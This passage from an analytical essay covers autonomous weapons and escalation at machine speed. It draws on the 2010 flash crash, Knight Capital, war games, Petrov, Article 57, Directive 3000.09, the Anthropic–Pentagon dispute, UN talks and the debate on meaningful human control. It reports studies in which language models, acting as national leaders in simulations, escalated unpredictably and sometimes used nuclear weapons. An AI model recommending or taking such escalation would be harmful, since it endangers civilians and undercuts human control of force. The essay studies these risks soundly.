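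In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By then, standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's computers stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange reopened with an auction to set a new price. Prices steadied, then began to recover.

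The five-second trading pause was too short for anyone to work out what was happening. If it helped, it did so by letting orders collect until there were enough buyers. Low prices attract buyers, but no similar incentive brings in people to stop a battle, so a pause in fighting would have to last long enough for people to think.

It is hard to know how much the pause helped, because prices might have recovered anyway. Economists still disagree about trading pauses in general, since exchanges use them only when prices are already unstable. The pause also covered only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices 60 per cent or more away from their 2:40 levels.

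The causes are also in dispute. *Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay by a US Army officer, a mathematician and a scholar of military ethics, calls high-frequency trading algorithms the primary drivers of the crash but acknowledges that the definitive cause is elusive. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, replied to the regulators that the big sale was part of a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume. It also said that its markets had functioned properly throughout, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

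Using records of every trade in the contract, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders bought and sold in the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. This makes it less likely that the fast programs malfunctioned. Their usual trading wasn't enough to steady the market this time, because they and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

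An army can test its drones in hundreds of exercises, see them behave sensibly every time, and still not know what they will do when they meet an enemy's drones, because it can't test the two together before a war.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It eventually lost more than $460 million. This happened because a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, which still held some long-disused code. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the SEC, the American market regulator, that code no longer counted completed trades properly, so it kept sending orders after the customers had got their shares.

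Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that identified an error. When it announced a $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) noted that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and that nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool ran late when trading was heavy, didn't display the limits and could not block an order. The account holding these positions had a $2 million limit, which it would have passed in about a second at the day's average pace, but Knight had not linked the limit to any automatic stop.

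While the system was still trading, Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run the old code too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for when staff should disconnect a faulty system.

Knight's losses did not come from a contest with a rival's machines, so the case is weak evidence about escalation. It is better evidence for automatic limits, because a person who intervenes in a fast-moving failure without knowing its cause may well spread it. The safest first action is usually to disconnect everything. Knight could have done that and lost some business, but an army that does it during a battle may lose the battle.

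### Why a war has no referee

After the crash of 1987, American exchanges introduced a mechanism to halt the whole market in extreme falls, and after 2010 they added a similar one for single shares. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the SEC's guide for investors, the exchange sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

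The exchange can do this because every trade passes through its computers. It can see all the orders, stop all trading at once and cancel trades afterwards. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay acknowledges that a battlefield has no such central point. Each force sees the enemy's actions only through its own sensors and controls only its own weapons, and a strike can't be cancelled once it has killed somebody.

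The essay nevertheless proposes a circuit breaker for war. States would agree by treaty on a measure of escalation that combined factors such as the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons. If the measure rose too quickly, software in every country's AI systems would pause or scale back attacks. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

The numbers of combatants and fronts grow over hours or days, so these measures would miss an exchange that unfolds in two minutes. Strikes per minute would be a better trigger. Verification is a harder problem. The essay cites the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, but its inspectors look for chemicals and factories, which are difficult to hide. A government could pass an inspection of its drone software and load a different version the next day.

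An aggressor might also stay just under the threshold, or seize an island and then rely on the breaker to protect the gain. The essay proposes refining the measure to catch subtler aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion. It accepts some tactical defeats to prevent a wider war, but a government that expects to be the victim may not accept them.

### What war games have found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), published by the American research institute RAND, describes a war game about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. It reports that the speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve, so a setting meant for controlling weapons also served as a threat. The game shows that informed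 players can escalate unintentionally. But people played the part of the machines, and one exploratory game can't show how often such escalation would happen.

In a later study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let five language models make the decisions. In each run, one model played all eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing among 27 kinds of action ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which a defence ministry would be very unlikely to put in charge. All five models are now obsolete, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

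In 2025 Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS tested seven AI models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios in the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* benchmark. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others. The benchmark was a questionnaire, so no opponent reacted to the models' choices. Still, the results suggest that a defence ministry could change how aggressive the advice it receives is just by changing supplier, perhaps without noticing.

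In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) pitted models against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. Threats more often led the rival to escalate than to back down. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever gave in. These models were newer and more capable than those of 2024, but their better reasoning did not guarantee restraint.

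Such a game gives a model no indication that anyone will really die, and the model was probably trained on many novels and histories in which crises turn into wars. The designer decides which actions are available and how the game describes their results. Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, advises both scepticism and concern about studies of models that launch nuclear weapons, which seems about right. The games with language models also proceed in turns, and a model has as much time as it needs for each decision. They are evidence about the advice a leader might get in a crisis, but they don't measure *r* for drones that reply within ten seconds.

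### How automation might calm a crisis

Some forms of automation could make war less likely to spread. If a ship's automatic defences stop a missile before it kills anyone, the captain has less reason to fire back at once. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there is a legitimate case for automation even in nuclear warning systems. Leaders may have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, and software that gathered and checked the evidence faster would leave them more of that time. This improves safety only if leaders use the extra minutes to think rather than to launch sooner.

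Machines can also be destroyed in place of people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate. He might have decided differently if Iran had killed a pilot. In the model, destroying a drone would have a lower *r* than killing a pilot.

But states will also send drones where they would hesitate to send pilots, and their enemies will be more willing to shoot at the drones. If each incident is half as likely to escalate but there are three times as many, the total risk goes up. Players in the RAND game seemed to find crewed forces a better deterrent, presumably because attacking them puts lives at risk. That risk to life also makes a clash between crewed forces more dangerous once it happens.

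Scharre worries that automation would have made the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 more brittle. A government can tell a ship's captain to use force in self-defence but not to start a war. The captain may not know exactly what this means, but will understand its purpose and do their best. A reply limit is a crude way to give machines the same order. It restrains them even when restraint is a mistake, and a limit of ten allows all ten replies even if a captain would have judged one to be too many.

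### Petrov's doubt

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet forces, was on watch in a bunker near Moscow one night in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported an American nuclear missile, then four more. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov had three reasons to doubt the warning. The satellite system was new, and he knew that new Soviet technology often failed. An American first strike with five missiles made no sense, because an attacker would launch everything. And when he called the ground radar operators, they saw nothing. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, though he later put the odds of a real attack at about even.

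Getto says instead that Petrov did not report the alert up the chain of command. The two versions may be compatible, since reporting a fault is not reporting an attack, but they differ on whether anyone above him heard about the alert that night. Getto also attributes Petrov's success partly to his having only one alarm to weigh and time to doubt it. A modern system might present dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

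The software processed satellite signals, while Petrov questioned the system as a whole, considering how it had been built and what an American president would want. Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that today's language models, unlike the rigid programs of 1983, can take account of the stakes and of what an attacker would plausibly do. Even a rigid program could have included two of Petrov's checks, by requiring the radars to confirm an attack and by treating a launch of only five missiles as suspicious. But somebody would have had to think of these rules beforehand, and the designers of the Soviet system evidently hadn't made the alarm depend on them.

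Petrov's case can't prove that people are generally better than machines at stopping a war. He is famous because he was right, but if the missiles had been real, the same reasoning would look like a disastrous failure to do his duty, and he thought they were about as likely to be real as not. The crew of the *Vincennes* also disregarded their computers, and they shot down an airliner. We also don't know that a different report from Petrov would have led to war, because people above him would have decided whether to launch, and they might have had doubts too.

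He also had minutes to decide. The two automated forces in the model would have fired hundreds of strikes while he was on the telephone to the radar operators. His example therefore offers little reassurance about an exchange in which replies come every ten seconds. It is a reason to keep people in decisions that allow time for such a call, particularly those about nuclear weapons, and to slow down other decisions where possible.

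### If one side stops first

In the model, a one-sided halt ends the exchange quickly. If a force stops just after firing its 130 strikes in round twelve, it takes about 195 strikes in reply, and then the enemy's machines stop because they have no new strikes to respond to. This assumes that the enemy's machines fire only in reply. If they also have a list of targets to attack unprompted, they will continue, and they will meet less resistance.

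The enemy may exploit the halt, for example by moving launchers or taking ground. A commander can reduce this danger by stopping only the attacks and leaving defences against incoming missiles on automatic. Surveillance should continue so that the commander finds out quickly if the enemy is taking advantage.

The enemy may also not realize that the other side has halted its attack. Its commanders will see fewer strikes, but they may think their own jamming is working or that the other side is reloading. Some strikes will also continue. In the earlier example of a mass drone attack, 128 of 290 drones carried on after the order to stop. If each of those triggers an average of 1.5 strikes in return, the enemy's machines will send another 192 strikes at a force that has already ordered a halt.

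The enemy may also think the halt is a trick. A commander who says "we have stopped" while drones are still arriving will look like a liar. It would help to say how many weapons can no longer be recalled, roughly where they are going and when the last will come down. The enemy could use this information to shoot the drones down more easily, but a force that no longer wants them to hit anything loses little by sharing it.

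A halt is easiest to believe when the enemy can see that the side making it has given something up. A navy could pull its drones back 50 kilometres, for example, which the enemy can confirm by radar. A statement that a software setting has changed is much less convincing, because the enemy can't see the setting.

### Hotlines and agreed pauses

Governments already use hotlines to explain themselves in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled through embassies. A hotline can help leaders clear up a mistake if they trust each other enough to believe the explanation. But the leaders have to be found and briefed, and their words have to be translated. Even if an unusually prompt call began two minutes after the first strike, the two forces would already be in their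 twelfth round of reacting to each other.

The automatic attacks therefore have to stop before officers call each other. Two governments could agree in peacetime that if either side's weapons made ten automatic replies in an area within a minute, both forces would suspend automatic attacks there for half an hour while officers talked. If each strike drew an average of 1.5 replies, the exchange would reach that limit in under a minute, after about 20 strikes. Either government could also trigger the pause by sending a code, which would need protection against forgery, as an order to stop its own drones does.

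Each side would rely on its own count of strikes, and the counts will differ. One navy may count ten while the other counts seven because it missed three that fell in the sea. The agreement should let the higher count trigger the pause, so that a missed strike doesn't keep the exchange going. This makes false pauses more likely, but half an hour without automatic attacks is a small sacrifice in a border incident. In a major war it would be a large one, and the arrangement probably wouldn't last.

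Keeping the forces apart is less ambitious and easier to check. If neither side flies armed autonomous drones within 20 kilometres of a disputed border, their machines have fewer chances to meet. A precedent is the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies, which set rules on dangerous manoeuvres after their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other at sea. It worked partly because captains could see when the other side broke it and both navies wanted to avoid collisions.

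### Ending a war fought at machine speed

In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre worries that on a battlefield too fast for people, leaders might still choose to start a war but lose the ability to control how it grows or to end it when they want to. He does not expect this, or the battlefield singularity, soon.

The fastest phase might be short. If each side in the model has 1,000 weapons, one side runs out after 160 seconds. People would then have to decide what to do with whatever remained, perhaps with their radars destroyed and little reliable information about what had just happened. They would be back in control of the war, but both countries would by then have a much stronger reason to continue it.

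Losing the machines would not settle the dispute either. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the ugly reality is probably that, for political reasons, people will have to suffer and die before wars end. A government that has lost a thousand drones can order more, and its citizens may hardly notice. Leaders usually make peace after weighing their losses against what they could still gain, which takes days or months however fast the weapons are.

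A ceasefire must then reach every machine. Some drones will be out of contact and some mines will be on the seabed, and a single late strike could restart the exchange if the other side's weapons still respond automatically. It would be safer to switch off automatic responses and wait for the permissions of any missing weapons to expire before announcing that the fighting is over. The two sides could also exchange lists of weapons they can't account for. Armies have handed over maps of minefields after earlier wars, and a list of lost drones would serve the same purpose if each side had recorded where its drones went.

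## What do law and military policy require?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the international rule that bears most directly on machine-speed attacks. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians low. They must also refrain from any attack that they expect to harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain. If it later becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm will be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack.

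The United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not ratified the protocol, but most governments regard its main precautions as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty. The American military accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

### Duties towards a strike that nobody sees

Governments generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, counting both humanitarian and military considerations. The law doesn't expect a destroyer's crew to study an incoming missile for ten minutes, because they don't have that long. But an army whose headquarters has the time and staff to spend ten minutes on each name Lavender produces would struggle to argue that only 20 seconds was feasible.

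Article 57 does not specify who must cancel an attack, but the natural reading is that the duty falls on anyone who learns of the problem and has the power to act. In the example of the radar-hunting drones, a watch officer who hears about the families in the barn has to exclude the farm or call the drone off. The law doesn't require this if enemy jamming has made it impossible. It also doesn't ban weapons simply because nobody can recall them; if it did, artillery would be illegal.

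But a commander cannot escape the duty by deliberately staying uninformed. The same article requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation. Lawyers disagree about how much monitoring this requires. At a minimum, a commander who has some drones with a working link and some without would need a reason to send the ones without a link over farmland.

What the law requires for each strike also depends on what counts as one attack. If every dive by a drone is a separate attack, a person has to verify each target and cannot leave that to the drone, because the law binds people. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander can verify what can be known before launch and rely on limits for the rest. The second reading has some support, because Britain and several other states declared when they ratified the protocol that they would weigh the military advantage of an attack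 as a whole rather than of its isolated parts.

Another article of the protocol limits that reading by prohibiting anyone from bombarding a town as a single target when it contains several clearly separate ones. Six drones hunting radars over a strip of fields might reasonably count as one attack, but six hunting vehicles across a city for twelve hours should not, because the commander would have too little idea of what they will meet. Article 57 therefore allows control to come from the management chain when the people who launch the attack can roughly foresee what the machines will do. When somebody has time to check an individual strike, "everything feasible" includes that check.

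### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't use the phrase "human in the loop". The department kept the "appropriate levels" phrase when it rewrote the directive in 2023 (CNAS, 2023), and American diplomats have made it central to their position at the UN. The Arms Control Association noted that neither version of the directive clarifies the phrase.

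An American paper for the 2018 UN talks described human judgment as wider human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who sets limits for six drones and launches them has exercised this kind of judgment without seeing any of their targets.

The directive's most concrete requirement is that testing give confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the period and area its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. A drone without a link can only end the engagement, but it doesn't have to do so just because the link has failed, provided it is still within its limits. The 2012 version of the directive forbade semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from picking new targets after losing contact. The current version omits this sentence,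 but a weapon designed to pick new targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and would normally need the two senior reviews.

The rules on stopping a weapon are looser. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The strictest wording is in the glossary, which defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one whose operators can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. None of these passages limits how long stopping a weapon may take or requires a link to a weapon in flight.

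In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense may also waive the two senior reviews on request. The general requirement to allow human judgment still applies, but the senior officials do not verify that the weapon meets it.

The directive does not apply to mines, so it would not cover the CAPTOR, a Navy torpedo in a capsule on the seabed, even though the CAPTOR chooses which submarines to attack. The directive also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which probably excludes software such as Maven that ranks targets for a person to approve. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* adds that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

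For autonomous weapons, the directive allows the management chain to exercise control and places most of its requirements on that chain. Before a system is fielded, for example, senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. They must also confirm that someone is monitoring for changes in the system's surroundings, data and use.

The update that the administration ordered in June 2026 does not appear to be public yet. A law passed in 2023 requires the secretary to tell the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of the Pentagon changing the directive.

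### The dispute with Anthropic

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Anthropic wanted to keep excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Pentagon wanted full use of the technology without the company's guardrails. Anthropic sued the administration in March.

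The two positions were closer on targeting than the dispute suggests. Anthropic's exclusion would keep Claude out of a drone that chooses and attacks its own targets, but it would not stop an officer from approving Claude's recommendations in 20 seconds each, because a person would formally make every decision. The "any lawful use" position leaves human control to the law of war and the Pentagon's own policy, neither of which requires a person to approve every strike.

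A supplier is also an odd choice to set such a limit. Anthropic knows better than most officers how its model fails, so it is worth listening to. But its restriction lasts only as long as the contract, and a competitor may accept different terms. Congress could impose the same limit on every supplier.

### Five seconds by law

In a 2026 brief, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress pass a law guaranteeing a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

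The brief argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, that their understanding improves up to about seven seconds, and that more time then brings diminishing returns. It relies partly on Lu and colleagues' motorway experiment, but in that experiment seven seconds was only enough to count the cars, not to place them or judge their speed.

Five seconds is also hard to reconcile with the brief's own argument that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less. The brief concedes that five seconds is a bare minimum and guarantees nothing without training and good displays. If an operator needs nearly three seconds to react, as drivers on average do, about two remain to look at the target. That may be enough time to stop an attack on an obvious ambulance, but not to work out whether a lorry is carrying timber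 or rockets.

The rule would do even less to limit the number of targets. An officer who spent five seconds on each could approve 720 an hour, and all 13,000 targets of the campaign against Iran in about 18 hours. The Israeli officers described reviews four times as long as the proposed minimum.

The proposal also would not help where time is shortest, because it sensibly exempts defensive systems, such as those on a destroyer whose crew has two seconds to decide. For weapons that search for and attack targets by themselves, its important requirement is that a person be involved at all. The drones that hunt radars would need a link to an officer for every attack. If the enemy jammed the link, the drones could attack only under a waiver. Jamming is now routine in war, so commanders might routinely ask for waivers.

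Congress would also have to decide whether a strike goes ahead if the person does nothing during the five seconds. The person is in the loop if the strike needs their approval, but only on the loop, with barely enough time to object, if it goes ahead by default. The brief's stated aim is to keep humans in the loop, so its proposal presumably requires approval. On that reading, it is the only proposal for conventional weapons discussed here that clearly calls for human control of each strike, apart from those it exempts.

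The same brief makes a less striking proposal that would affect more of the management chain. Before the Pentagon awarded a contract, an AI system would have to meet standards for robustness, human oversight and explainability, and its maker would have to document its training data, known failures and proper uses. The brief gives an example that shows why the documentation would be useful. Maven's image recognition was trained on pictures of the Middle East, so a commander who had read such a document would have expected it to work poorly when American forces used it to follow refugees in Ukraine in 2022. It worked better after they added satellite images from Ukraine.

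So far, Congress has mostly asked for information. It requires notice of changes to the directive and yearly reports on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. In March 2026 a group of senators wrote to Hegseth to ask about the bombing of the school at Minab and other civilian casualties in Iran.

### What the UN draft would limit

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) worked on possible elements of an agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), is more specific about limits than the American directive.

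| | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| Time and area | Finish within both, end the engagement or ask the operator | Restrict both |
| Targets | A substantial change needs a new review | Restrict the types, and attack only military objects |
| Number of attacks | Not mentioned | Restrict it |
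| Stopping | Clear procedures for deactivation | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism that disables or destroys the weapon by itself, or both |
| Legal force | Pentagon policy | None |

The twelve-hour order for the radar-hunting drones would probably satisfy the draft, because it restricts the targets, the area, the hours and the number of attacks. The draft doesn't require anyone to see the individual strikes, or require a link for a stop order if the drones disarm themselves when their permission ends. The attack on the barn could still happen under an order that satisfies the draft.

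The draft firmly prohibits using such weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The specific limits are weaker, because states only "should" adopt them. States should also ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement. This could conflict with Annett and Giordano's proposal for software whose weights shift with the context, depending on what counts as significant.

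The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed it. The experts changed the draft before adopting it, so the December wording is a guide to what they discussed but not to everything they agreed. In the automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the outcome monumental, while Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The removed text included wording on human control, according to the Korean weekly 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). In *UN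 Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also said the report fell short of the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

A United Nations transcript records two statements from the experts' last day that show the extent of their agreement. The chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it to do. On that reading, an Aegis ship's defences would seem to count even when the crew fires every missile by hand. A weapon does not count if it attacks only a particular group of targets that people have selected, such as one formation of tanks, but it does count if people specify a class of targets and the machine chooses among them. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction.

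Turkey's delegate then stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Earlier in the talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects its target. Turkey's statement in effect accepts that they could. Russia went further at the September meeting, calling human control important but leaving its forms and methods to each state, which would let every government judge whether its own controls are adequate.

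In a working paper for the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended stricter rules. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and allow attacks on objects only if those objects are military by nature, such as a tank or a radar but not a house that soldiers happen to be using. These rules would keep autonomous weapons away from the targets that need the most judgement, though they would not return each strike decision to a person. Engineers could also test whether a weapon follows them, which they could not do for "context-appropriate" control.

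### The review conference of November 2026

The treaty's members met in Geneva for five days in November for a review conference to decide the next step. According to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a clear majority halfway through the conference supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

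*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording of a proposal was cut back during negotiations. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disagreement, and somebody had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained an offer to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and they were removed by half past three.

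The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, the experts will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

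Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as states did to ban landmines in 1997 after similar frustrations. Løvold thinks serious states will now have to. A treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the countries most likely to use these weapons, but it might still make the weapons harder to sell and embarrassing to use. Even the strongest version considered in Geneva would not necessarily have required a person to approve each strike, because it would have built on a draft that allows control through limits set in advance.

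### Britain and China

Since 2022, British policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand, so Britain accepts management-chain control more openly than most countries. In November, Overton's article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), raised concerns about how British plans for autonomous targeting would affect human control and civilian casualties. It also criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. That failure would weaken management-chain control, because officers who supervise by results need to know when a strike has killed the wrong people.

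China has sounded stricter, but its definition is narrow. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five basic characteristics of the weapons at issue, including that nobody can stop the device once it has started and that it can learn and extend its own abilities. A drone with a working off switch would therefore fall outside the definition, however many targets it chose by itself. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, China's delegate welcomed the experts' report and supported developing rules by consensus, but did not mention human control. On this evidence, China accepts control from above and might be satisfied with just the ability to stop a weapon.

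### Nuclear weapons

Governments have made their strongest commitments to human control for nuclear weapons, where they have the fewest decisions to make. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not part of either joint statement.

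These pledges do call for human control of each decision to use nuclear weapons, which nuclear powers can accept because they expect to make such a decision rarely or never. Human control over "informing" the decision matters as much as control over the launch itself. A president who has ten minutes and sees only a machine's conclusion that missiles are coming is in the loop in the same sense as an officer who has 20 seconds to assess a target. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the information behind it.

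In 2023, members of both American parties introduced a bill to bar spending on any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it, but the defence act for 2025 includes a milder statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

None of the pledges covers conventional attacks on nuclear forces. If a drone hunting air-defence radars destroyed an early-warning radar by mistake, the strike would not breach the pledges, although the country that lost the radar might fear that a nuclear attack was imminent.

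## Is supervision from the management chain real control?

Most rules on autonomous weapons allow people to exercise control through limits they set before a mission. The usual standard, meaningful human control, doesn't settle whether that is real control. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, when it argued for control over individual attacks. Governments found the idea easy to support because it was simple to grasp and left the details open. But Ekelhof (2019) writes in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that nobody knows what the phrase means.

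The standard philosophical account of meaningful control is by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, and is summarised by Nayak and colleagues. For people to have meaningful control over a system, it must respond to the reasons that matter to them, and its results must be traceable to someone who understood what it could do. In the earlier example of the radar-hunting drone that killed people sheltering in a barn, the attack was traceable to a commander who knew how the drone worked. But the drone did not respond to the presence of families in the barn, which was a decisive reason not to attack.

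That reason would have affected the attack if a watch officer had called the drone off, or if a sensor could have detected people behind the radar. The theory therefore requires human reasons to affect the attack somehow, but it doesn't require a person to approve each one. The dispute is over whether orders given hours earlier can meet that requirement.

### The case for a person at each attack

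In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini make the fullest argument that human control should normally extend to each individual attack. They give people three jobs. The first is to catch mistakes that a machine makes and a person would not, as when image-recognition software took school buses for ostriches in tests designed to fool it. The second is to be someone a court can hold responsible. The third is to decide whether somebody dies, which they think only a moral agent should do.

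They grade control by how much the machine leaves for a person to do.

| What the person does | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|
| Selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| Chooses among targets that software suggests | Always |
| Approves or rejects targets that software has selected | If states agree on an exception, for example for planned attacks, or in deserts and on high seas without civilians |
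| Watches, and can veto an attack | If states agree on an exception, for defences that fire only at objects |
| Nothing after activation | Never |

Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is stricter than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests, because an officer who approves targets that software has selected does not meet it. But choosing 95 of 100 targets that software suggests is much the same as approving 95 of 100 that it selects. How closely the officer examines the targets matters more than this distinction, and Amoroso and Tamburrini also want machines to present their evidence and reasons in a form that people can follow.

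Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that limits set in advance can replace human supervision during an attack. Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition, can search for radars for up to nine hours, and in that time the enemy may park a radar beside a school. The Dutch government has argued that control at the planning stage is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this may work when planners know the target beforehand. When a weapon looks for targets of opportunity, the state still owes civilians a duty of care but has nobody in a position to carry it out.

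They do accept limits set in advance if these restrict the area and time so tightly that people have in effect chosen the target. A salvo of missiles that divide one particular line of tanks among themselves meets that test. Britain's Brimstone missile does not when it is in the mode that searches a box on the map, though they call this a borderline case. That mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how small the search area has to be.

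Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience for keeping people in lethal decisions. He was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. He authorised fire on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, but he wants a person to decide in close ground combat, because a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. His own case supports this only weakly, since a person made the decision and got it wrong. It is better evidence for having someone who will admit a mistake, as he did immediately.

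Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the Red Cross asks for less than they do. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and would allow others within limits if a person could step in. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid any weapon with less human control than their default until states agreed to exempt it. Governments would have to agree on each exception, though in November 2026 they could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. A ship's automatic defences would be in breach until governments exempted them.

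Requiring approval for each attack also has a military drawback. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* accepts that this is meaningful control but objects that it cancels the advantage of autonomy. An article in War on the Rocks adds that a system sometimes works worse with a person in the loop. It also suggests that the right form of control depends on whether people want it for safety, responsibility or dignity. A second sensor might improve safety more than a tired officer would, but it can't be held responsible for an attack.

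### The case for command

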